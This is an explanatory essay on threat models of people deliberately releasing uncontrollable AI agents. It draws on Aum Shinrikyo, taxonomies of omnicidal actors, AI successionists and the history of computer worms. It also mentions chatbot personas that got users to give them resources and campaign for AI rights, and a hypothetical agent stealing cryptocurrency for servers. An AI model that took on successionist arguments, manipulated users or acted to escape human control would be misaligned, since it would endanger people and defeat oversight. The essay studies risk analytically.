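Bengio's warning about genocidal humans assumes that a few people want to kill almost everyone and would act on it. The closest well-documented example, which did not involve AI, is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists and a doctrine that welcomed mass death. On 20 March 1995, ten of its members took part in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) puts the toll at 13 dead and thousands injured, far fewer deaths than the cult had hoped for.

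### A billion dollars and a guru

Aum grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara started in the mid-1980s. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes his teaching as a mixture of Buddhism, Hinduism, Christian writings about the apocalypse and science fiction, including Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series. Asahara predicted that the United States would soon start a third world war with Japan, and that only his followers would survive it. He also taught *poa*, or altruistic murder, and a follower who believed in it could think of killing strangers as a kindness. According to the Kirkus review of Robert Jay Lifton's book on the cult, the doctrine held that the killer helps the victim on to a higher level of being.

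The cult made money from electronics businesses and restaurants, and members signed their estates over to it. Japanese police put its assets at more than a billion dollars at its height, according to the Mackenzie Institute's *Terrorism Profiles*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* says that the cult recruited clever young graduates, often from elite families, who wanted a more meaningful life, and that it claimed 40,000 members worldwide.

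Aum planned to rule the world, but Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, calls it one of Japan's smaller and less successful new religions, and thinks its failure to attract more people helped to turn it violent. Kallenborn and Ackerman link the turn to Asahara's failure to win a seat in parliament in 1990. But members had already murdered a lawyer who was working on a lawsuit against the cult, along with his wife and baby son, in November 1989.

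Before the subway attack, Aum tried at least nine times to carry out biological attacks, and every one failed. It also looked for nuclear weapons and a machine for causing earthquakes. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that the failures were partly due to the organisation itself, because a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group is a bad place for sound scientific judgement. This seems right, since the devotion that made Aum's scientists willing to kill for Asahara is unlikely to have helped them tell him when an idea was bad.

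One cult is weak evidence that anyone mad enough to want the apocalypse is too mad to bring it about. Reader stresses that Aum was ready to kill, not just to fantasize, and that it tried to use nearly every weapon it made. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed former leaders of the cult for a report from the think tank CNAS (2011). The team compared dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless and some are loaded.

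### Who would press the button

In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres complained that people who study threats to humanity had written at length about dangerous technologies but hardly at all about who would use them. Torres proposed a new subfield to study "agential risk", which is the risk that comes from the person, group or machine that might use a world-destroying tool, rather than from the tool itself.

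*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) explains the idea with two imaginary worlds. In the first, nearly everybody has access to many weapons that could end civilisation, but everybody is a pacifist. In the second, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population has access to it, but everybody is a psychopath. The first world is safer despite having more weapons, so the number of weapons alone is a poor measure of the danger.

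Torres then asks who would press a "doomsday button" if one existed, and lists five types of actor:

- superintelligent machines, which might destroy humanity out of malice or because people were in the way of some other goal;
- "idiosyncratic" actors with a private grievance, such as school shooters;
- ecoterrorists who think the biosphere would be better off without people;
- religious terrorists who believe that the world must end so that a better one can begin;
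- rogue states.

A deliberate launch would involve two dangerous agents at once, the programmers and the machine. Torres notes that programmers might build a hostile superintelligence on purpose, and that they would then be an agential risk themselves, even though the machine would do the killing.

The list gets much shorter when the aim is human extinction, because anyone who wants everyone dead must also want to die. States generally want to survive, and most terrorists want to survive too, or at least want their people to. Even a suicide bomber dies for a group that is supposed to live on. Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. Heaven's Gate, an American cult, wanted only its own. In 1997, 39 members killed themselves, believing they would board a spacecraft, and they didn't try to kill anyone else. Aum roughly wanted only the deaths of others,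 since it looked forward to billions of people dying but expected its own members to survive.

Torres's later *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) sorts actors by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. This is an improvement, because many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal. Aum belongs mainly in the apocalyptic war category. Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs by post in a campaign against industrial society, wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to die out.

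Classifying people by their beliefs is still difficult. In August 2016, Torres gave Islamic State as an example of a movement that had advocated something like killing everyone. That December, Torres wrote that weapons of total destruction would get in the way of the same group's plan to control the Middle East. Both descriptions are partly right, and which one a government should plan for depends on whether it goes by the group's prophecies or its behavior. Asking who would press the button is also an unreliable test. Torres thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed it. Perhaps they would, but nobody can check, and being willing to press a button doesn't show that someone would keep working toward the same end for years, as Aum's scientists had to.

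Torres also distinguishes terror from error, and suspects that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose. Suppose that 500 people have a doomsday button and each has a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or under 1%, so disaster within the decade is about 99% likely. The 1% is invented, but the example illustrates why reckless launchers could matter more than misanthropic ones. Terror can also turn into error if someone intends a limited massacre but causes a much larger one. That seems especially likely with a weapon that makes its own decisions after its owner has lost control of it.

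### Why scholars of terrorism are doubtful

Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, accept that some individuals want humanity dead, and consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will see this as the answer to their problems. They doubt that such people can do much alone. Destroying humanity has so far seemed to require a group, and a group usually needs a shared ideology, because family loyalty or thrill-seeking will seldom persuade people to help end the world.

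They find only three ideologies that could plausibly motivate someone to kill everyone. The first, which Aum held, is the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a new one. The second is extreme environmentalism. The third is a strict form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that reducing suffering is what counts. This strict form seems to imply that painlessly ending all life would be a good deed, but they know of no violent group that has adopted it. Overall, they call the likelihood that terrorists will do existential harm "extremely low" in the near to medium term.

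Most violent groups also have goals that killing everyone would defeat. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland to become part of a united Ireland, which would have been pointless if no one were left to live there. Torres agrees with the terrorism scholars on this, and they disagree mainly about how much attention the exceptions deserve.

People who announce terrible aims mostly don't act on them either. Rose Hadshar calculated in *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (2022) that between 2010 and 2019 there was about one terrorist attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide, and about one for every 3 million in Western countries. The rates were low even in groups that Hadshar defined partly by their members telling pollsters that violence was sometimes justified. Most attacks killed nobody, so attempts to kill everybody must be far rarer.

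The aftermath of the subway attack is a warning against reading too much into one case. According to Reader, nobody in the US administration had heard of Aum beforehand, and the shock persuaded officials that the future of terrorism would be chemical, biological and apocalyptic. A few specialists disagreed, among them David Rapoport, who thought the new spending very wasteful. In September 2001, al-Qaeda killed thousands of people with hijacked airliners. Some analysts now think the United States had neglected more ordinary methods of attack because it was fixated on Aum's.

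### A calculation

The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that for any act, however self-defeating, some small fraction of humanity would choose it. Bengio's worry about wide access then comes down to a multiplication:

expected launchers = people with access × share with the intent and the persistence

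Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one person in 100 million would want to launch an AI agent capable of causing a catastrophe in order to kill as many people as possible, and would persist until they had launched it. If ten million people have access to such an agent, the expected number of launchers is 0.1. If a billion have access, it is 10. If people decide independently, there is about a one in ten chance of at least one launcher in the first case, and at least one is almost certain in the second.

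Nobody knows the share, and the answer moves in step with it:

| Share with intent and persistence | 10 million people with access | 1 billion people with access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1 |

One in 100 million would mean about 80 people alive today. If Kallenborn and Ackerman's "handful" were the full count, the share would be nearer one in a billion. Hadshar's figures can't settle this, because they count attacks per year rather than people, and hardly any of those attacks aimed at mass killing. In the bottom row, with a billion people, even the lowest of these shares gives one launcher.

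The formula also treats the share as constant, which it probably isn't. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that it rises and falls with social conditions, and that totalitarianism increases it by radicalising both believers and victims. His main example is a fictional astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. Publicity might also increase the share. Bostrom expects that a first attack with some easy new weapon would give many more people the idea.

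The sum leaves out reckless launchers, and also people who would like AI to succeed humanity but don't want anybody killed.

### What an AI agent would change

The strongest reason for scepticism is the need for a group, which Kallenborn and Ackerman find reassuring, but a capable agent could replace much of that group. Aum had to find scientists, convert them, house them and keep them loyal, and it ran a business empire partly to pay for this. A person with a good enough agent would not need a doctrine that anyone else could believe. The threat would then include Torres's idiosyncratic actors, who may be the most numerous type but have mostly lacked the means.

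An agent would also reduce the skill and patience the work requires. Aum's members carried on through years of failure, which few people with a grudge would do. The owner of ChaosGPT only had to type five goals. So the two halves of the formula, access and the share of people who qualify, aren't really independent. When an agent does more of the work, people need less persistence, so the share who qualify rises along with access.

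An autonomous AI would suit some of these people badly, though. Aum's followers expected to inherit the Earth, so a group like that would presumably prefer an AI it could command. Kallenborn and Ackerman raise the worse possibility that someone might release a superintelligence because they mistakenly believed it shared their ideology.

Other obstacles would remain. People would still be defending themselves, many with their own AI, and a deluded owner could still give an agent deluded instructions. The formula counts people who launch an agent, most of whom might fail, as Aum mostly did despite having a billion dollars and its own laboratories.

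The police would also still be looking, but Aum's history gives little reason for confidence in them. In 1994, a nerve gas attack on a residential neighbourhood in Japan killed seven people, and the authorities established that Aum was responsible only when they reinvestigated after the subway attack. Someone who launches an agent alone has no disciples who might defect or talk. An agent running on rented machines leaves records with the companies that own them, but someone has to recognise what the records mean.

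## People who would welcome AI replacing humanity

Successionists would accept or welcome AI inheriting the Earth, whereas Aum's followers expected to inherit it themselves. Most successionists who have explained their views in public don't want to kill anybody. But some have worked at leading AI laboratories or run the companies that own them, so they have been far closer to powerful AI than any cult. The 2023 paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* includes successionists among those who might release a rogue AI on purpose.

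### What successionists claim

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to match human intelligence within about fifty years, and thought of them as humanity's offspring, who would go off to seek their fortunes while their elderly parents faded away. People who didn't want to fade away might transfer their minds into machines. This was mostly a prediction, and Moravec was cheerful about it because he thought something of humanity would live on. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay by Jan Kulveit that collects many such statements, quotes him calling the machines "ourselves in more potent form".

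In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, who built hardware for artificial brains, predicted a war later this century over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects vastly smarter than any person. He expected it to kill billions. His "Cosmists" want to build artilects because they see this as humanity's destiny, and they accept the risk that artilects will exterminate people. His "Terrans" would sooner kill the Cosmists than take that risk. The Cosmists come closer than anyone else in this section to planning a deliberate launch, but they are a group de Garis imagined. He sympathised with them and also wanted to warn people about them.

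Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is known as a successionist only through other people's accounts. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that in 2015 he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't think people should let digital minds take over. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay, draws on the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and says it would be wrong to restrain it. Neither account reports him saying that humans should disappear.

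Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has said much more. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview for his podcast, got him to set out why he thinks it is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
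2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion covers augmented humans as well as AI. He allows that the results could be good or bad, but still encourages people to feel proud. He told Patel that, from the "point of view of the universe", the universe is moving from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work, such as animals, to things that minds design. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades.

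The Wall Street Journal's writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and he thought "it would be OK" if people really were holding the universe back. Yet he told Patel that change should be voluntary and that nobody should impose it. These views seem hard to reconcile, since people killed by an AI would presumably not have agreed to it.

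Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about what should take over. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to replace them. Vox describes a talk in which he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. On this view, a successor that felt nothing would be a disaster. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction. When Robert Wright interviewed him in January 2026, they discussed which kinds of succession to avoid.

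The physicist Guillaume Verdon started the online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. In the founding text, which Kulveit quotes, he argues that physics favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. He has also written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Anyone can adopt the label, and some people who use it probably just like technology and dislike regulation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile, but that isn't evidence of his views on human extinction.

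### The case for a handover

None of these people makes the whole case, but it is possible to assemble a fairly good one from what they have said:

1. What matters about a life is the mind that lives it, whatever species or material that mind belongs to.
2. AI minds could have far more of whatever makes a life worth having.
3. AI will end up with most of the power whether people like it or not.
4. Resisting would cost more than planning a handover, because it would mean conflict between people, or with AIs that resent their treatment.
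5. So people should pick a good successor and hand over to it.

The first step of the argument is persuasive. If friendly, intelligent aliens landed tomorrow, it would be monstrous to torture them because they weren't human. But this is a reason to care about AI minds as well as human ones, not a reason to replace humans. People who object to speciesism in farming generally want farmers to stop killing animals, and they don't propose replacing the animals with more intelligent beings.

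A successionist who argues from "AI minds matter" to "AI should replace people" must also claim either that AIs and people can't share the universe or that creating better lives makes up for ending existing ones. A reader of *Alignment and succession*, a critique of the ideology, avoided both claims with a comparison to forests. The reader would be delighted if a much better forest existed somewhere and would happily replace some poor forests with it, but wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. On this view, there would be room for a great many AIs as well as people.

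Sutton provides most of the support for the claim about power. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps, perhaps too readily. Intelligence doesn't automatically turn into power, since the cleverest people seldom run countries, though a gap much wider than the one between people might change that. The lack of a world government makes it hard to stop everyone, but governments have restricted some technologies without one. Sutton also gives no date for the succession, so even if it is inevitable within 500 years, it might still be avoidable for the next 50.

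The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, because they might eventually assert themselves as humanity's successors. This is a real worry if AIs come to want things for themselves, but it is a strange reason to build AIs that do.

Forethought, a research organisation, makes a more modest case for handing decisions to AIs, arguing that they would make much better ones on many important subjects. It prefers AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy, because it thinks locking in present human values would miss almost everything of possible value. The proposal doesn't require humans to die out, but people would have to know that the AIs they appoint are wiser, so it gives no support to someone who would release an AI without knowing this.

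### What critics reply

The successor might have no experiences. Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious, and an unconscious one could still write poems, run factories and spread across the galaxy. If Faggella is right that consciousness is what's worth preserving, handing over to an unconscious AI would end it. This objection has less force against Sutton, who talks about what is most "interesting", and hardly any against Verdon's appeal to physics, since a process can turn energy into entropy without anyone feeling anything. But people who hold those views still have to explain why a universe with nobody in it would be good, and a tendency in physics doesn't show that it would be.

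A conscious successor might also have terrible values. Sutton suggested to Patel that people can choose whether to think of AIs as humanity's offspring. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be right to worry about handing them power. Kulveit adds that an AI may become persuasive long before it becomes wise. Some personas of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model had already got users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, but few people would want GPT-4o to run the future.

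Few surveys cover succession itself, but American polls on nearby questions suggest that the public would be unlikely to consent to it. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 adults, 69% were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that most Americans wanted expert-level AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports a 2026 survey, found that people were fairly comfortable with AI having a role as long as it didn't make the final decision.

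Sutton answers that most people have never had much say over atom bombs or governments either. That's true, but many people would take it as a reason to give the public more say. Kulveit thinks succession would in practice come about by force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future.

Even if AI replacing humanity were inevitable, that wouldn't justify bringing it about, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually doesn't justify murder. Kulveit also points out a slide from "some form of succession might one day be good" to "the succession we are likely to get is good". Someone could accept the first claim and think the second is crazy.

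*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that successionists should not rush, even by their own standards. If the goal is a civilisation that spans many galaxies and lasts for billions of years, each year of delay would lose at most a few galaxies, while rushing risks producing a worthless successor. This argument seems right to me for anyone who cares what the successor is like, and it should make Faggella's followers more cautious than the average AI company.

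### Why the view spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it relieves a tension, not because its arguments are good. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but are speeding it up anyway, and they want to believe they are good people. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete and want to be on the winning side. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves these conflicts by making the builder a hero and the frightening outcome a happy one. Nobody has to design the story, because people try out variations on old ideas about progress, children and civil rights, and the comforting ones catch on.

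One reader objected that this method could discredit any belief. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people worry about AI catastrophe partly because they enjoy having a secret, important insight, but the reader didn't think this explained why most thoughtful people worried about it. Kulveit replied in the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes, and that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything in subjects as hard as ethics and the far future.

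The objection is good. Kulveit's account may explain why a false belief would spread, but it can't show that the belief is false, as he acknowledges. He also offers no data. It would help to know, for instance, whether researchers become successionists before or after they join an AI company.

If he is right, though, most successionists may be less dangerous than they sound. Someone who adopts the view to feel better about their job already has what they wanted and can go on working as before. Someone who takes the argument seriously enough to ask what it requires of them is more worrying.

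### From approval to release

Approving of AI succession, openly building toward it, and releasing an agent now without anyone's permission are different things, and the evidence for each gets much thinner from the first to the last.

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on "worthy successors" to humanity, where Vox's reporter met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Attendees didn't necessarily support the idea, and one speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. But over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

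Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 about an influential person who worried "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", meaning humans. Sun didn't think this belief was common inside the laboratories. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, likewise told the Wall Street Journal's writer that few people held such views but that those who did were in positions of great influence. Vox calls successionism "not a fringe view", which is compatible with both accounts if Vox is referring to the influence of successionists and not their number. These are all anecdotes, mostly anonymous, and can't establish what share of AI researchers are successionists.

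It is harder to tell who is building toward succession, because their work looks the same as everybody else's. Page ran Google when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Sutton later helped to lead DeepMind's office in Alberta, and he still studies how agents can learn from experience. Verdon has a company that aims to make the world's most efficient computers. Each may have brought succession closer, but so have thousands of engineers who would hate the idea, and all three had ordinary scientific or commercial reasons for their work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions a more explicit attempt, a church called Way of the Future, founded in 2015 to worship a godhead based on AI, though founding a church is very different from releasing an autonomous AI.

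None of the people named here is known to have launched an agent meant to escape human control. The closest case may be Automaton, the self-replicating agent project, but its creator sounds more like an enthusiast than someone who has thought carefully about replacing humanity and wants it to happen. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because for most of the time since 1988 there was no agent worth releasing, and a quiet release might not have been reported.

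Still, successionists have reasons not to launch autonomous AI themselves. Someone who wants a worthy successor shouldn't want to release an unworthy one, such as an agent that steals cryptocurrency to pay for its servers. Someone who thinks succession is inevitable has no need to risk prison to bring it about. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary and expects superintelligence to take decades, and both views count against a secret launch.

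These reasons could weaken. An AI might seem worthy, at least to an admirer who overrated it. Governments might restrict AI so tightly that succession no longer looked inevitable, and a believer might then decide to act before it was too late. De Garis's Cosmists face roughly this situation, as the Terrans move to stop them. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, Sutton already argues against centralised control of AI "based on fear/safety". He proposes decentralised cooperation instead, but a less patient reader could decide to launch an autonomous AI.

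A person might also come to believe that a particular AI is conscious and held captive. This belief requires no theory about the universe and gives the person a reason to act immediately. Kulveit notes that some chatbot personas thrive by claiming to be conscious and triggering people's protective instincts. Admirers of these personas may be more likely to launch an autonomous AI than a professor with a long-term view, although most would have only rented access to a model.

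Even a small number of successionists could matter inside the AI companies, because they could have access to the models. Suppose 5,000 people could get hold of a leading private model, 1% of them are successionists, and one successionist in a thousand would release it. The expected number of launchers is 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.05. For misanthropes, using the earlier illustration's rate of one in 100 million, the expected number is 0.00005, a thousand times lower. All of these figures are invented, and the one in a thousand is the least certain. But successionists are clearly more common in the AI industry than people who want to murder everyone, so even a slight willingness to act would make them the more likely launchers.

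An ordinary employee who wanted to launch an autonomous AI would have to get past the company's security, but an executive might not have to break any rules. A biologist in New York told Vox's reporter that people should ask AI how best to merge with humans and then "take it off the leash". The head of an AI lab who felt the same way could give an agent more freedom than the safety staff advised and release it as a product. This would be a deliberate launch if they didn't care whether anyone could stop the agent, but outsiders might not be able to tell it from any other release.

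## Computer worms as a precedent

There are no reports of a successionist releasing an AI that nobody could call back, but people have been releasing worms since the 1980s. Worms are simpler programs that copy themselves from one computer to another across a network. A worm searches for a machine with a security flaw or a weak password and uses that to run its own code there. The new copy then searches for more machines. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) distinguishes worms from viruses, which attach themselves to other programs and can't run on their own. A worm needs no further instructions once its author has started it, so the history of worms is some evidence of what happens when people release software that acts on its own.

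### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. At the time, the internet linked about 60,000 computers. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls the worm the first major attack on a whole network. Morris wanted to show how poor network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction. He released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from. It got into machines by exploiting bugs in two common programs, guessing passwords, and moving between computers that trusted one another without a password. He meant it to use little computing time so that it would spread widely unnoticed.

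Spafford, who wrote before Morris had explained himself in public, warned against reading a motive into the code, though he noted that it contained nothing designed to damage a system and nothing to stop it spreading. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible for Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) summarised Cornell's own inquiry for the university's newspaper. The panel found no evidence that Morris intended the worm to multiply uncontrollably, but accused him of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. It also suggested that he may have been too absorbed in his creation to have a clear purpose. That seems plausible, because he could have demonstrated the same flaws on a handful of machines.

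The worm did its harm by overloading computers. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* gives a timeline for the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. Within 77 minutes of the first infection, so many copies were running that nobody could use it. An administrator killed them all, but 21 minutes later new copies had overloaded the machine again, and he shut it down.

### Why one copy in seven was too many

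Morris had foreseen this problem. When a new copy arrived on a machine, it checked whether another was already running. If so, one of the two, chosen at random, was supposed to quit. Administrators could easily have defended their machines by running a harmless program that posed as a copy of the worm, so Morris had one copy in seven skip the check. Seeley calls these copies "immortal" because they never risked being chosen to quit.

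(The Second Circuit describes the rule a little differently, with the worm copying itself every seventh time a machine answered that it already had a copy. Seeley and Spafford worked from the program itself, so their version is probably the more accurate.)

Suppose that 70 copies reach one machine in an evening, and that the check otherwise works perfectly. About 60 of them check, and all but one eventually quit. The other 10 skip the check and stay. The machine ends up with 11 permanent copies, where a worm without the exception would have left one. In general:

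permanent copies ≈ 1 + (arrivals ÷ 7)

This would have done little harm if new copies had arrived rarely. Restarting a machine killed the worm, and most machines restarted every week or two, so at seven arrivals a week only one or two spare copies would have built up before a restart cleared them. But Morris badly underestimated how often they would arrive. Spafford's timeline includes a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department that logged more than 225 attempted infections in seven and a half hours. If every attempt had succeeded, the formula would give about 33 permanent copies by morning.

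The problem also compounded, because every copy searched for more machines to infect. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that analysed the worm, point out in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that a machine with several copies spread the infection faster, perhaps in proportion to their number. A machine with 11 copies might then attack its neighbours 11 times as often, and one in seven of the copies that got through would also be permanent.

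Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, but there were others. Copies chosen at random to quit did a lot of password guessing first. Several copies arriving at once could fail to detect each other. New copies had no record of where the worm had already been, so they often attacked the machine they had just come from.

Morris's worst mistake was therefore a precaution against people stopping his program. He had also wanted the worm to stay hidden, but it slowed machines so drastically that administrators noticed it.

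### Six thousand machines and a late warning

News reports put the number of infected computers at 6,000, a figure that has been repeated since. According to Eichin and Rochlis, two MIT officials told a television crew the day after the release that the internet had 60,000 computers, and guessed that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters got 6,000 by applying that percentage to the whole internet. Cornell's panel couldn't confirm the total but thought it was "surely in the thousands". Spafford's estimate of less than 5% of machines would mean fewer than 3,000. According to the Second Circuit, the cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

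When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 the next morning, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network engineers. It began, "There may be a virus loose on the internet", and gave three steps for stopping the worm. But to fight the worm, operators had shut down a computer that relayed the list's mail, and the message was stuck there for almost two days.

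This delay mattered because Sudduth's message explained how the worm was using the program for looking up users, which the defenders didn't know. An engineer at Berkeley had posted a warning an hour earlier, but it was only general. One person at Berkeley worked out the method later that morning, but colleagues didn't read the email explaining it for 12 hours. Teams at MIT and Purdue worked it out only around six in the evening. Cornell's panel considered Morris's efforts to stop the worm minimal and noted that he never told anyone in a position of responsibility about it.

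Morris regretted the release within hours, but he had built no way to recall the worm. He could only offer advice, and the worm had disrupted the network he needed to send it. Network monitors were still recording attempted infections in early December.

### Later worms, from kindness to extortion

Whoever wrote Welchia, a worm from August 2003, apparently wanted to help. A week earlier, another worm called Blaster had begun infecting Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It was also programmed to delete itself in 2004. Nobody has identified the author, so the wish to help is inferred from the code. Criminals also patch the machines they infect, to keep out rivals, but they seldom program their malware to delete itself. As Welchia searched for more machines to patch, it flooded networks with traffic,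 disrupting the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in desks. The idea of a helpful worm was not new. Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* mentions that researchers before 1988 were developing worms to install software updates.

Slammer, released in January 2003, is the clearest case of a worm spreading faster than people could respond. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its growth from the traffic it sent to networks they were monitoring. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red, a worm from 2001. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. At its initial rate, one copy would have reached that number after about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. It took about ten minutes to infect more than 90% of the vulnerable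 machines, because the copies clogged the networks they were spreading through.

Slammer was so fast because the whole worm fitted into a single packet, the unit in which computers send data over the internet. An infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies. The worm contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disrupted flights, cash machines and the terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came too late to limit the infection. It also identifies two mistakes in how the worm picked its targets, so many copies could reach only part of the internet. Nobody has established who wrote the worm or why.

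Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Its creators wanted a network of computers that they could rent out or use for fraud, and they briefly used it to sell fake antivirus software. Each infected machine regularly tried a list of newly generated web addresses, any of which the creators could register to send it new instructions. Security companies and internet registries began taking the addresses first. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, and the defenders organised internationally to block those too. The creators eventually gave up on it, but about six years later researchers could still see nearly a million infected machines.

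Mirai's creators lost control of its code in 2016 by giving it away. Three young Americans built it to knock rival Minecraft servers offline and make money. It took over cameras, home routers and other devices by trying factory-set passwords, and at its peak it controlled around 600,000. That September, one of the three published the source code on a hackers' forum, probably to make it harder to prove who had written it. Other people soon had their own versions. In October, an attack using Mirai-infected devices made Twitter, Netflix and other major websites unreachable for many users. In November, a variant crashed the routers of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers while trying to infect them.

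Eichin and Rochlis, who analyzed the Morris worm, explain that their team reconstructed its source code but decided not to publish it. They worried that anyone could add a destructive line to working code, whereas writing a new worm from a description took real skill.

The WannaCry worm spread in May 2017, encrypting files and demanding about $300 to unlock them. It used an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. If they were right, the attack was state policy as well as an attempt to make money.

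Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, unintentionally stopped most of the spread within hours. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it to track infections. The worm was programmed to quit if the address responded. Its creators may have added this check to avoid running on analysts' test machines, where any address may appear to respond. Versions without the check appeared within days.

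### How far the precedent goes

These cases support the claim that people will release self-spreading software for many reasons, including curiosity, kindness, profit and state interests. None of the people who wrote these worms seems to have wanted mass death. This suggests that reckless launchers may be more common than misanthropic ones, as Torres suspected. But the evidence is limited, because no worm of the time could have killed a large part of humanity, so someone who wanted to do that had little reason to write one.

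Worm writers have lost control to different degrees and at different times. Morris couldn't steer his worm at all, but the people who wrote Conficker and Mirai sent orders to their infected machines and got some use out of them. They lost control later, when defenders took over the addresses the machines contacted for orders or other people started using the code. None of these writers could reliably recall every copy. Removal depended on the owners of the infected machines, each of whom had to notice the problem and act, so copies of Conficker were still running years after anyone had a use for them.

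Famous worms are also a biased sample. Many self-copying programs must have died out with little notice, so this history can't be used to estimate how likely a release is to get out of hand. It does show that an author's good intentions and technical skill are poor protection when one does. Morris and Welchia's author both tried and failed to limit the load their worms put on other people's machines.

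Worms have been manageable partly because each one repeats the same few tricks, so a patch that closes the flaw it exploits stops it from spreading on any machine with the patch installed. An expert told IT World Canada that Slammer was fairly easy to remove by restarting the server, then either patching it or closing the port, the numbered channel through which the worm entered. But people have to install the patch. Microsoft had published one for Slammer's flaw six months before the worm appeared, and one for WannaCry's two months before.

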